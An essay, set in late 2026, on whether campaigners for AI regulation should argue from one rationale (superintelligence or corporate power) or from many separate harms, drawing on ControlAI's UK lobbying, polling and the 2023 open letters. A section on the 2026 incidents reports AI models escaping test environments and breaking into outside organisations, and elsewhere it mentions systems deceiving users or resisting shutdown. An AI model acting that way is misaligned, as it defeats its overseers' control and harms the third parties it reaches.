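# One shared reason or many separate harms: how advocates of AI regulation should argue for slowing AI

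## The question and the people who argue about it

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have different reasons. Some worry about biased decisions or lost jobs, some about children who confide in chatbots, some about biological weapons or the power of a few technology companies, and some think AI could kill everyone. Many of them would like companies to slow their development of more capable AI, but they disagree about how to argue for that.

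The disagreement comes up when a group writes to legislators. The letter can focus on a single danger, for instance that people may lose control of AI, or it can give a paragraph each to bias, biosecurity and unemployment. A single danger is easier to remember, but a legislator who doesn't believe in it will find no other reason in the letter to act. A list gives her more chances to find something that worries her, but she could address each harm with a separate law (an audit for bias, checks on orders of synthetic DNA, money for retraining) and pass all of those laws without slowing AI. Campaigners write such letters regularly. In October 2026, an organisation called Guardrails Action told politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation, as Gold reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026).

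### Rationale, demand and message

A demand is the policy that a group asks for, such as a pause in training, a licence or an audit. The rationale is the reason it gives for the policy, such as preventing extinction or protecting jobs. A message is the wording it picks for a particular audience, which may contain only part of the rationale. Someone who fears extinction above all can honestly talk to a school board about chatbots and homework if she worries about that too. People who call for advocates to "unite" often don't distinguish between these, but advocates can unite on a demand for different reasons, or agree on the reason and want quite different laws.

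| | Shared demand | Separate demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared rationale** | Every member asks for a ban on superintelligence because it might kill everyone. | Every member fears extinction, but one asks for a ban and another for licences. |
| **Separate rationales** | A child-safety group and a consumer group both ask for a freeze on new models, each for its own reason. | A drivers' union asks for a human in every robotaxi, while researchers on bias ask companies to disclose their training data. |

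A November 2026 lawsuit belongs in the lower left cell, though it doesn't fit perfectly. Four advocacy groups, among them the consumer organisation Public Citizen and the child-safety group Heat Initiative, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI from developing and releasing new models. The speakers quoted in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* gave different reasons for this one demand. Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund objected that a handful of billionaires were deciding the future without the public. Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative talked about chatbots that had pushed children toward suicide.

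The plaintiffs made a different argument to the judge. Their complaint relies on incidents in which AI agents acted without human intervention and on the companies' own warnings of catastrophe. Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* reports that they allege a breach of California's unfair competition law. A court can do much more about an unlawful business practice than about billionaires having too much say. But Istook also told reporters that the companies were racing to build systems they might not be able to control, so the plaintiffs' rationales overlap more than the table suggests.

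Slowing AI means lowering the pace at which companies develop or deploy more capable AI. Measures that do this range from a one-month delay in a release to a ban on superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Extinction risk is the risk that advanced AI kills all humans. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive. Present-day harms are those people already attribute to AI in use, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and damage to children.

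### Who wants AI regulated, and what they fear

Much of the vocabulary comes from two fields, AI safety and AI ethics. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) distinguishes them mainly by emphasis. He is a mathematician who has tried to work in both, and he admits his heart is mostly in safety. He says safety researchers study what happens once AI becomes capable enough to compete with humanity for control. They argue, roughly, that someone may soon build a machine far better than people at whatever it takes to gain power, and that unless its makers get its goals right, it may put other ends above human welfare. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and PauseAI all campaign on this fear.

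AI ethics deals mostly with technology that people already use. Its researchers work on bias, social justice, privacy, intellectual property, the energy that AI systems consume, and the effect of deepfakes on democracy. Many also distrust the companies that build these systems and see those companies' choices as the problem.

Thorburn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, trace most of the quarrel between AI safety advocates and AI ethics researchers to their different estimates of one risk. Safety advocates generally think that, if the technology keeps developing, somebody will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers put the chance of that in the foreseeable future at close to zero. The two groups therefore disagree about urgency, where money should go and how drastic a law may be. They also come from different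 academic cultures, and the blunt questioning that is normal among safety researchers has felt like an interrogation to people at ethics conferences.

Thorburn and colleagues nevertheless regard the picture of two camps as a caricature, and I think the evidence bears them out.

Some people on the political left and right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously, and others on both sides dismiss it. Many advocates belong to neither side.

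Unions most fear that their members will lose their jobs, but they don't all make the same demands. In *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026), Bomey quotes Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at a Cornell institute, as saying "There is no single voice for labor." Bomey reports that the Teamsters, who represent drivers, want to keep robotaxis and autonomous trucks off the streets unless a human "safety operator" is on board. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, is asking state legislatures to restrict health care decisions that no human oversees and the surveillance of workers. The electrical workers and plumbers have formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data centres, because their members build them.

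Child-safety groups point to injuries that have already happened. Besides the suicides, Istook spoke of AI tools that turn children's ordinary photos into sexual abuse material. The worry of faith and family groups is harder to summarize. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute describes the choice behind it as one between AI that replaces people in ever more roles and AI that protects dignity, liberty and communities. The teachers' and actors' unions and PauseAI also endorsed the declaration, so these groups can agree on at least one statement.

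Opponents of data centres often start with local complaints. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance, a political fund allied with the Democrats, told Holzman in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers* that these include noise, higher electricity rates and companies that try to steamroll state and local governments. Her organisation's research found that people objected most to data centres built specifically for AI, which she took to mean that they were worried about more than an ugly building nearby. That reading is plausible, though Thomas has an interest in it because she wants Democrats to campaign on the issue. Truthout's *The Fight Against Big Tech’s AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* goes further and treats data centres, licence-plate cameras and the displacement of workers as parts of one struggle against "tech oligarchical power".

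From here on, "regulators" means advocates like these, who ask for rules. Official agencies have less freedom to choose their arguments, because the statutes that empower them also limit the reasons they may act on.

### How the split became public in 2023

The two research fields had been at odds for some time before newspapers noticed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter has collected more than 31,000 signatures. Its central demand was narrow, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that it did not imply a ban on all AI research or on products already on the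 market.

The reasons ranged much more widely. The letter's writers asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate even the fulfilling jobs, develop minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. The letter was thus already an attempt to argue from many separate harms. Its writers cited work from both fields, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models.

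Three days after the letter came out, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a co-author, whose "Stochastic Parrots" paper the letter had cited, published a critical reply through the DAIR Institute (2023). They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, and agreed that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI, but they rejected the letter's rationale. They wrote that the "powerful digital minds" were imaginary and that the worry about them came from longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future and that they consider a dangerous ideology. The harms they listed were exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and take responsibility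 for what their products produce.

The reply goes too far when it claims that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms, since the letter has passages on propaganda, jobs and tech leaders. But the letter treats these as questions about the future and describes no one who has already been harmed, whereas the reply describes artists whose work companies took and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems. Mitchell also objected to the letter's demand. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

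Two months later another group of experts tried the opposite method. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It mentions no other harm from AI and proposes no policy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, the statement was kept short deliberately so that scientists who might disagree on the likeliest risks or the best remedies could still sign it. In the table's terms, the signatories shared a rationale and left the demand open.

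The sentence was also a message, and it was narrower than its sponsor's views. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment alongside extinction as risks to address now. Few critics acknowledged this. Complaints that talk of extinction distracts from present harms multiplied after the two texts appeared, while Häggström found hardly any calls for ethics researchers to keep quiet.

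Opponents of regulation saw less difference between the two sides. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, mention a venture capitalist's manifesto, popular in Silicon Valley, that put "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy". They think the feud was helping to leave the industry's lobbyists unopposed.

### The positions in late 2026

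The choice of reasons matters more now than it did in 2023, because lawmakers may be about to act on them. Scripps News reports that some heads of AI companies support slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. Democrats who stress the need for regulation have just won back Congress. Employees of AI companies have also asked the US government for a slower pace, in a letter that WFTV covered in July (*Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development*, 2026).

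Some advocates would base the whole campaign on preventing superintelligence. *Keep the Coalition Large*, an essay on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a coalition that anyone can join, whatever they think of AI art, drone warfare or self-driving cars. On this view, a general stand against AI would turn away people who could help with the most important goal, preventing superintelligence.

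Others also want a single rationale but find it in unaccountable corporate power. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than fifty member organisations, introduces itself by accusing a handful of corporations of wanting to decide everyone's future. This rationale can cover bias, surveillance, lost jobs and even the race to superintelligence, because advocates can blame each on a company that nobody could stop.

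A third view, opposed to both, is that advocates should argue each harm separately, with its own evidence and remedy. A parent whose child was hurt by a chatbot could then argue for regulation without having an opinion about superintelligence, and legislators could pass a bill on hiring software without waiting for a treaty.

The remaining position is that advocates should share a demand and leave each group to its own reasons. Arnold and Toner recommended independent audits and a public system for tracking AI incidents because both fields could support these policies "for their own reasons". The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement gave one reason and made no demand, has since moved some way in this direction. It has promised to deliver signatures to lawmakers from Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition for a global slowdown through international agreements. The petition's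 web page mentions scams, deepfakes, copied artists and children shaped by algorithms, as well as the possibility that AI will be the last thing that ever happens to humanity.

People who hold these positions disagree about which harms would shrink if AI slowed down, what persuades the public, what members give up when they join a broad coalition, and how much each kind of campaign has won.

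## The case for one rationale: preventing superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone. If they are right, a ban has to hold in every country that could build one, and governments and factions that distrust each other will all have to agree to it. This is why they care so much about the coalition's size in *Keep the Coalition Large*.

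### Why nothing should be packaged with survival

Each further position that a coalition requires its members to accept can only shrink the group of people who accept them all. For example, a coalition that opposes both autonomous drones and superintelligence will lose a general who fears superintelligence but wants the drones for his army. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that nothing should be packaged with human survival. They don't ask anyone to give up other causes, and they urge people who worry about deepfakes to work on deepfakes, as long as nobody has to share that worry to help ban superintelligence.

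The argument for a single rationale draws on the Cold War. East and West each saw the other as a terrible threat, and neither changed its mind, but both also saw nuclear war as a threat to humanity and treated it as a separate kind of problem. A Western government could reason that it would rather face a hostile Soviet Union with a low risk of nuclear war than with a high one. That was reason enough to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and to negotiate nonproliferation treaties. In the same way, a drivers' union and a robotaxi company could keep fighting about robotaxis while both supported a ban on superintelligence.

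The comparison shows that enemies can cooperate without first settling their quarrel. It is less helpful for explaining how they come to believe in the same danger, because nobody has seen what a superintelligence does. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their direct line in 1963, both knew what a nuclear bomb had done to Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis was less than a year old.

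The argument also doesn't show that a campaign should argue from one danger alone. Yudkowsky and Soares object to conditions of membership, but a campaign could require only that its members support a ban and still talk to drivers about jobs and to parents about chatbots.

### Why drastic laws need an accurate picture of the danger

Joseph Miller met with doubts from some people in AI safety when he announced a joint protest by PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns mainly on current harms. Miller was enthusiastic about the protest. In his experience, most people in AI safety like the idea of such protests but have misgivings when they have to work with groups that don't emphasise existential risk.

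These misgivings come partly from the kind of law that the doubters think would help. They have in mind an international pause that the United States would have to negotiate with China, or a rule that no private person may own more than eight of the graphics processors that AI runs on. A politician who is worried about deepfakes has no reason to vote for either. She might if she believed that the companies are deliberately trying to build something more capable than any human, that they want AI to take over the work of improving AI, that nobody knows how to control such a system's goals, and that no company or country will stop while its rivals continue.

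The case for preventing superintelligence is hard to get across because many listeners, sometimes even people at AI companies, hear "superintelligence" and picture a better chatbot. A campaigner who has a politician's attention only briefly therefore has to spend most of that time correcting the picture. If she talks about biased hiring software instead, she may win some sympathy, but the politician will still be thinking of ordinary software.

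Legislators' understanding of the reason for a training pause also matters after the vote. A legislator who supported the pause because of deepfakes could reasonably trade it away for a good law on deepfakes.

The argument assumes, though, that no modest policy would be enough. If a measure such as mandatory audits would greatly reduce the danger and lacked only votes, it would matter much less why anyone voted for it, and campaigners should collect support wherever they could find it. People who make the argument generally accept this.

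### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, has tested this approach on politicians. Its staff began briefing members of the UK's parliaments in late 2024 with no contacts there. They wrote to as many as they could and met them individually to explain the risk of extinction from superintelligence and ask them to sign a public statement. They wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that politicians would know about the danger and know that their colleagues knew too.

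*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez delivered between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians in person. Of the whole sample, 42% sat in the House of Commons and 35% in the House of Lords, and most of the others belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. Once 40 or 50 politicians had signed, they began introducing their colleagues. Whether a politician had a background in computer science or had worked on other coordination problems, such as the environment, mattered more than party, though she had expected the parties to react differently. She advises against changing the message to suit a party, because politicians compare notes.

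Early on, staffers and MPs told her that nobody would add their name to a statement containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza) puts the number at 125 by 5 May, 93 of them from Westminster. The analysis comes from members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and declares the conflict of interest. A Fortune article, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), puts the number at more than 125. ControlAI publishes the supporters' names.

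lgonza found that about 48% of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign when ControlAI met them signed. About three full-time staff did this work. That rate is high for an unfamiliar and alarming claim, especially since extinction messages have done poorly in tests on the public. But politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email.

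#### What the politicians signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than the briefings. It first notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for making extinction risk a global priority. The signatories then state that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. The statement also praises specialised AI for contributing to science, medicine and growth.

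A politician could therefore sign without herself claiming that AI might kill everyone, and without asking for a ban. lgonza describes the text as recognising extinction risk, which is a fair description of its first sentence but little evidence of how firmly each signatory believes it. García Martínez says ControlAI first got politicians to agree on the problem, then moved on to prohibition as they came to understand it better. ControlAI's later statement for Canada, summarised in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, calls from the start for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

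The campaign does support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about who will join. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer and now one of its leading voices, told Ahmed that Britain depends completely on American and Chinese models. She wants formal recognition that superintelligence is a security threat, but she also wants "serious and significant investment" in British AI, so a coalition against AI in general would have lost her.

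It offers weaker support for the claim that present-day harms are a distraction. García Martínez partly credits deepfakes. After new tools spread sexualised images on a large scale, some parliamentarians began to doubt that existing law was adequate and wanted to understand AI better. A holder of the one-rationale view can reply that deepfakes only made parliamentarians willing to listen, and that the briefing persuaded them. Even if that is true, it is a reason to mention deepfakes.

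#### From signatures to a bill

In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, the Labour MP and ControlAI supporter Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

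Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would prohibit developing superintelligence in the UK, create criminal offences with large fines or prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. It would also allow the state to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources from which someone could build such a system. The bill defines superintelligence by its threat to the state, as a system that could seriously damage the country's security because it can displace or circumvent "relevant human authorities". In his speech, Sobel likewise called superintelligence a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The underlying fear was still that people would lose control of AI, but ControlAI and its allies now had a message that any politician who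 cares about national sovereignty could repeat.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 to pursue a treaty. The letter is better evidence for the campaign than the 125 signatures, because its signatories asked for an actual ban. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

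Support from legislators does not guarantee a law. Sobel introduced a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually no government support. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted it would go little further without ministers' support. lgonza accepts that signatures are not policy. The same analysis counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. So the campaign did best among backbenchers, who can draw attention to a danger, but had hardly any access to the ministers who decide what becomes law.

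#### Doubts about the danger

Ministers also had a substantive reason, which was uncertainty about superintelligence itself. In December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in a written answer that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but that people must take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In January, the Lords heard that people still disagreed on how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). These doubts do the most damage to a campaign when preventing superintelligence is its only reason for slowing AI.

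Campaigners at ControlAI treat doubt mainly as a lack of information. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were often surprised to learn that AI systems sometimes deceive their users or resist shutdown without being programmed to, and she thinks lawmakers have too little time to find this out themselves. The signatures suggest she is right about many of them. But people who have studied AI for years also disagree about the danger, and a briefing won't resolve their disagreement.

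Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against a future superintelligence "can only rally so many people", and that people in AI safety sounded the alarm before they had built a coalition broad enough to turn public anger into political action. ControlAI's method avoids part of this problem, since a hundred legislators are easier to reach than a hundred thousand marchers. Even so, lgonza notes that the British campaigns that did change the law or the constitution also had many public supporters.

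### How the incidents of 2026 changed the argument

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. In September Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning the company's models, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

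ControlAI had collected its 125 signatures by May, so these events can't explain them. But by September its supporters could name the company that AI agents had attacked, whereas before July they had to rely on laboratory results and expert opinion to argue that agents might escape their makers' control. Berger told Ahmed she couldn't believe how far she had to scroll through the news to find the story.

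Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and let AI for science, defence and business continue. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) tells governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. It also rejects the calls for "pacing" AI development that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI made after Coxon's resignation. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* argues that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", because if superintelligence will kill everyone, a three-year delay means that everyone dies three years later.

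"Nothing" is too strong, because a delay would give governments time to negotiate the treaty Miotti wants. But under his argument, governments could ban superintelligence and leave alone the systems that worry unions and parents, which is awkward for advocates who hope that the fear of extinction will slow AI generally. American supporters of a ban have been less careful to separate superintelligence from other AI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposal would add a moratorium on AI development more generally until the United States has safety rules.

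The incidents also support responses other than a ban. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet. A legislator could conclude that companies need to isolate their tests better and that the government needs an emergency switch. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed such a switch as a "vital safety net", and the government rejected that too.

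Other politicians were ready to act without deciding whether AI could cause extinction. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, argued in an open letter that governments must step in whether or not the warnings from AI companies' employees are genuine. His letter is some evidence against the idea that only politicians with an accurate picture will support strong measures, though he asked the United Nations to intervene, which commits nobody to very much.

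By the end of November the Prime Minister was using much of the same language. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the four guardrails he proposed: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. He took up the G20 part of the September letter, but his guardrails do not include its main demand, a ban on superintelligence.

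ControlAI's part in this is hard to measure. Its staff had briefed the Prime Minister's office, but before Burnham took over in July. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he cited a letter from the government's own AI Security Institute, whose experts had concluded that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement. He had also just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He may have found it easier to repeat the argument in public because a hundred legislators already knew it, but he probably would have said something similar without them.

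A Commons committee went further than Burnham that month, and justified its proposal largely by economic growth. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee cited an estimate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that people and businesses will adopt AI only if they trust it. It recommended a regulator with the legal power to pause high-risk training. This would slow AI, though it is much weaker than a worldwide ban and Miotti would call it insufficient.

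## The case for one rationale: unaccountable corporate power

A few companies decide which AI systems to build, when to release them and how much risk everyone else should bear. The people affected never agreed to those decisions and can do little to reverse them. Some advocates would base the whole campaign to slow AI on this complaint, because they think it explains almost every harm that advocates usually cite, including extinction.

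### How one cause could produce many harms

According to this argument, a company that releases a product early collects the revenue, while much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. The company will therefore take risks that those people wouldn't accept, unless somebody can stop it. People who hold this view think hardly anybody can now, partly because the companies lobby against laws that would give workers, courts or agencies that power.

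Employers buy software that sorts job applications because it saves them time, and applicants it wrongly rejects may never learn why, so the seller loses little by selling it before anyone independent has tested it for bias. Similarly, where staff have no union, an employer can replace its call centre with a chatbot without bargaining over who loses their job or who gets the savings. Competition adds to the problem with the most dangerous models. A laboratory that spends another six months on tests may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't, while everyone shares the danger if its model escapes control or helps someone make a weapon.

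An advocate can accept this argument without deciding how capable AI will become. If language models are only unreliable imitators of human writing, companies are using the promise of human-level AI to attract money and to excuse the damage their products do now. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases, the public has a reason to slow them down and hold them accountable. This accounts for much of the argument's appeal, because safety advocates and ethics researchers disagree most about how likely superintelligence is.

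Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these the "symptoms" of a disease, "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives", which he thinks people who fear extinction have been trying to treat from another angle. He also has a practical reason for starting with the symptoms. Organisers on the left build campaigns around the people a problem hurts most because those people fight hardest, and he doubts that talk of extinction among rich men in San Francisco will bring hundreds of people to a protest.

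Campaigners against superintelligence make the same complaint about consent. When the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, its director Anthony Aguirre objected that no developer had "been asking humanity if this is OK".

McCoy's comparison is too strong, though. Corporate power is often a better explanation of why nobody prevented a harm than of how it arose. Hiring software can pick up bias from an employer's past decisions, and a city council that wrote its own software from the same records would have the same problem. The council answers to voters, who might make it fix the software sooner, so accountability still matters. But an accountable developer can do harm too, so some of these harms would remain even if corporate power were made accountable.

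### Power as the obstacle to other laws

In a more modest version of the argument, advocates need to deal with the companies' power first because it stands in the way of every other law they want. The AI Now Institute, the research organisation that published Brennan, Kak and Myers West's *Artificial Power* (2025), takes a similar view. It warns that unless people "contend with the power vested in these firms", they won't be able to hold the industry accountable in any meaningful way. Its directors, Kak and Myers West, had already criticised the nine "insight forums" on AI that US senators held in 2023 as a "stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. They said the resulting list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law.

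Companies also benefit when advocates fight each other, as Arnold and Toner warned. *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* (Transformer, 2024) describes the lobbying that both sides faced while they quarrelled. Meta had about thirty lobbyists working on AI. OpenAI called for regulation in public while it lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Members of the European Parliament held two-thirds of their 2023 meetings on AI with companies and trade associations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying. Meta's Nick Clegg advised people to worry less about "speculative future risks" and more about current problems. Transformer suspects that Meta was encouraging the quarrel to stop any regulation from passing. That may be true, but Transformer's only evidence is that Meta stood to gain.

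This is a good reason for ethics and safety advocates to stop attacking each other, but it gives them less reason to adopt a shared rationale. As Transformer itself notes, both groups supported the AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, and they did so without agreeing on which harms matter most.

Some advocates think "safety" is the wrong name for a common cause. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, argues that politicians like the phrase "safe AI" because it joins the two groups, but that it leads them towards standards, reports and audits, which companies can comply with while they go on collecting data and weakening their workers' position. Chen compares this to the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans' "right to safety" from lawless violence. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa has argued that this promise turned an effort to end violence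 into a project to modernise the police. Chen concludes that people who care about AI's present harms should resist the broad label. His warning could also apply to "corporate power", because politicians can use a broad complaint about companies to justify a weak law.

### What makes a frame broad enough

In the sociology of protest, a "frame" is an account of what is wrong, who is responsible and what to do about it. David Snow and Robert Benford observed that some frames are general enough for several movements to use, and called these "master frames". One of their examples is the equal rights frame, which the American civil rights movement developed and campaigners for women and disabled people later applied to their own grievances.

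Snow and Benford distinguish restricted frames, which fit one group's problem, from elaborated frames, to which other groups can add their own problems. A frame also has to seem true to people, match their experience, and fit the stories and values they already have. Corporate power meets most of these criteria. A driver, an illustrator and a parent can each name a company that made a decision affecting them without consulting them. Superintelligence is a more restricted frame, and nobody has experienced it.

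Corporate power is less useful as a rationale for deciding which policies to demand. A group that takes up equal rights has a fairly clear demand, that the law treat its members like everyone else. "Rein in the companies" could mean higher taxes, stronger unions, breaking up Google or a pause in training, so people can agree with the slogan and still want different laws.

### What British voters chose

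Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a June 2026 report on British opinion, is the best evidence that this frame can unite people who disagree about nearly everything else. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for the report in November and December 2025, giving a weighted sample of 2,774. Diffusion was particularly interested in people who had left Labour, because many were moving to Reform UK on the populist right or to the Greens on the left.

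Respondents had to choose between two statements. One said that we need to rein in "the unchecked power of the billionaires and wealthy corporations" who use technologies like AI. It came in two versions. The "wealth" version said they were expanding their fortunes at the expense of millions of people's jobs and wages, and the "takeover" version said they were taking control of too many aspects of people's lives and the country. The opposing statement said we need to support the businesses, engineers and scientists behind innovations like AI, because these help the economy and national security.

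Overall, 63.5% chose to rein in billionaires and 27.1% chose to support business. Diffusion's results by voting intention don't separate the two versions.

| Would vote for | Rein in billionaires | Support business | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% | 4% |

Diffusion calls this the only frame it tested that bridges the divide between Green and Reform voters, but its own data contradict that. In one group of respondents, 57% of Green voters and 57% of Reform voters said it was "extremely" or "very" important for Britain to develop its own AI "rather than relying on technologies from the United States". People who want to slow AI can't do much with that result, since a British AI industry would mean more AI development. But 78% of all respondents wanted the government to have powers to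 investigate, audit and, if necessary, halt risky systems. This policy was more popular than the attack on billionaires, although it was set against a weaker opposing statement, that Britain should trust AI companies to manage safety voluntarily.

Answers to the billionaire question are also weak evidence about whether people want to slow AI. Someone could agree with the first statement because she worries about wages, or because she thinks rich people pay too little tax. In its web summary of the survey, Diffusion describes the result as a wish to rein in "the US tech billionaires behind AI", although neither version of the statement mentioned the United States. The summary also lists Labour voters' support as 73%, compared with 62% in the full report. Diffusion writes there that people are "not asking for less technology", though 65% of them thought AI was developing too fast.

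The question measured which side people were already on. Diffusion also played its respondents five messages to see how they reacted, but the billionaire statement wasn't one of them, so the survey doesn't show whether hearing it changes anyone's mind.

### Harms that companies don't cause alone

A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus has motives that no company shares. Someone who holds the corporate-power view can answer that a company trained the model and may have released it without adequate safeguards because a rival was about to release its own. This answer is reasonable when the terrorist uses a commercial chatbot, but it doesn't work if he uses a system that a government or university built.

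Accidents in public laboratories are harder to fit under this rationale. A government could train a powerful model in its own laboratory, with no shareholders and no product to sell, and lose control of it. Advocates could widen the rationale to cover all unaccountable power, including that of governments that hide their research from the public. But it would then lose some of its appeal, because people know who the tech billionaires are and can picture what restraining them would mean.

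Accountability also may not be enough for people who fear extinction. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a publicly owned laboratory with an elected board would be as deadly as a private company. Elected officials might be less willing than a company to take the risk, which would matter a lot. But voters could also approve the project if they were told it would cure cancer.

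### Whether curbing the companies would slow AI

The usual remedies for corporate power are antitrust law, which breaks up dominant companies or stops them from merging, and public ownership. Neither would necessarily slow AI. A court that split one large AI company in two might leave two laboratories racing each other, though each would have less money for large training runs. A state-owned laboratory might try to catch up with China. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Trump administration regards slowing down as a threat in itself, and a Treasury official said America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Public ownership wouldn't remove that concern about China.

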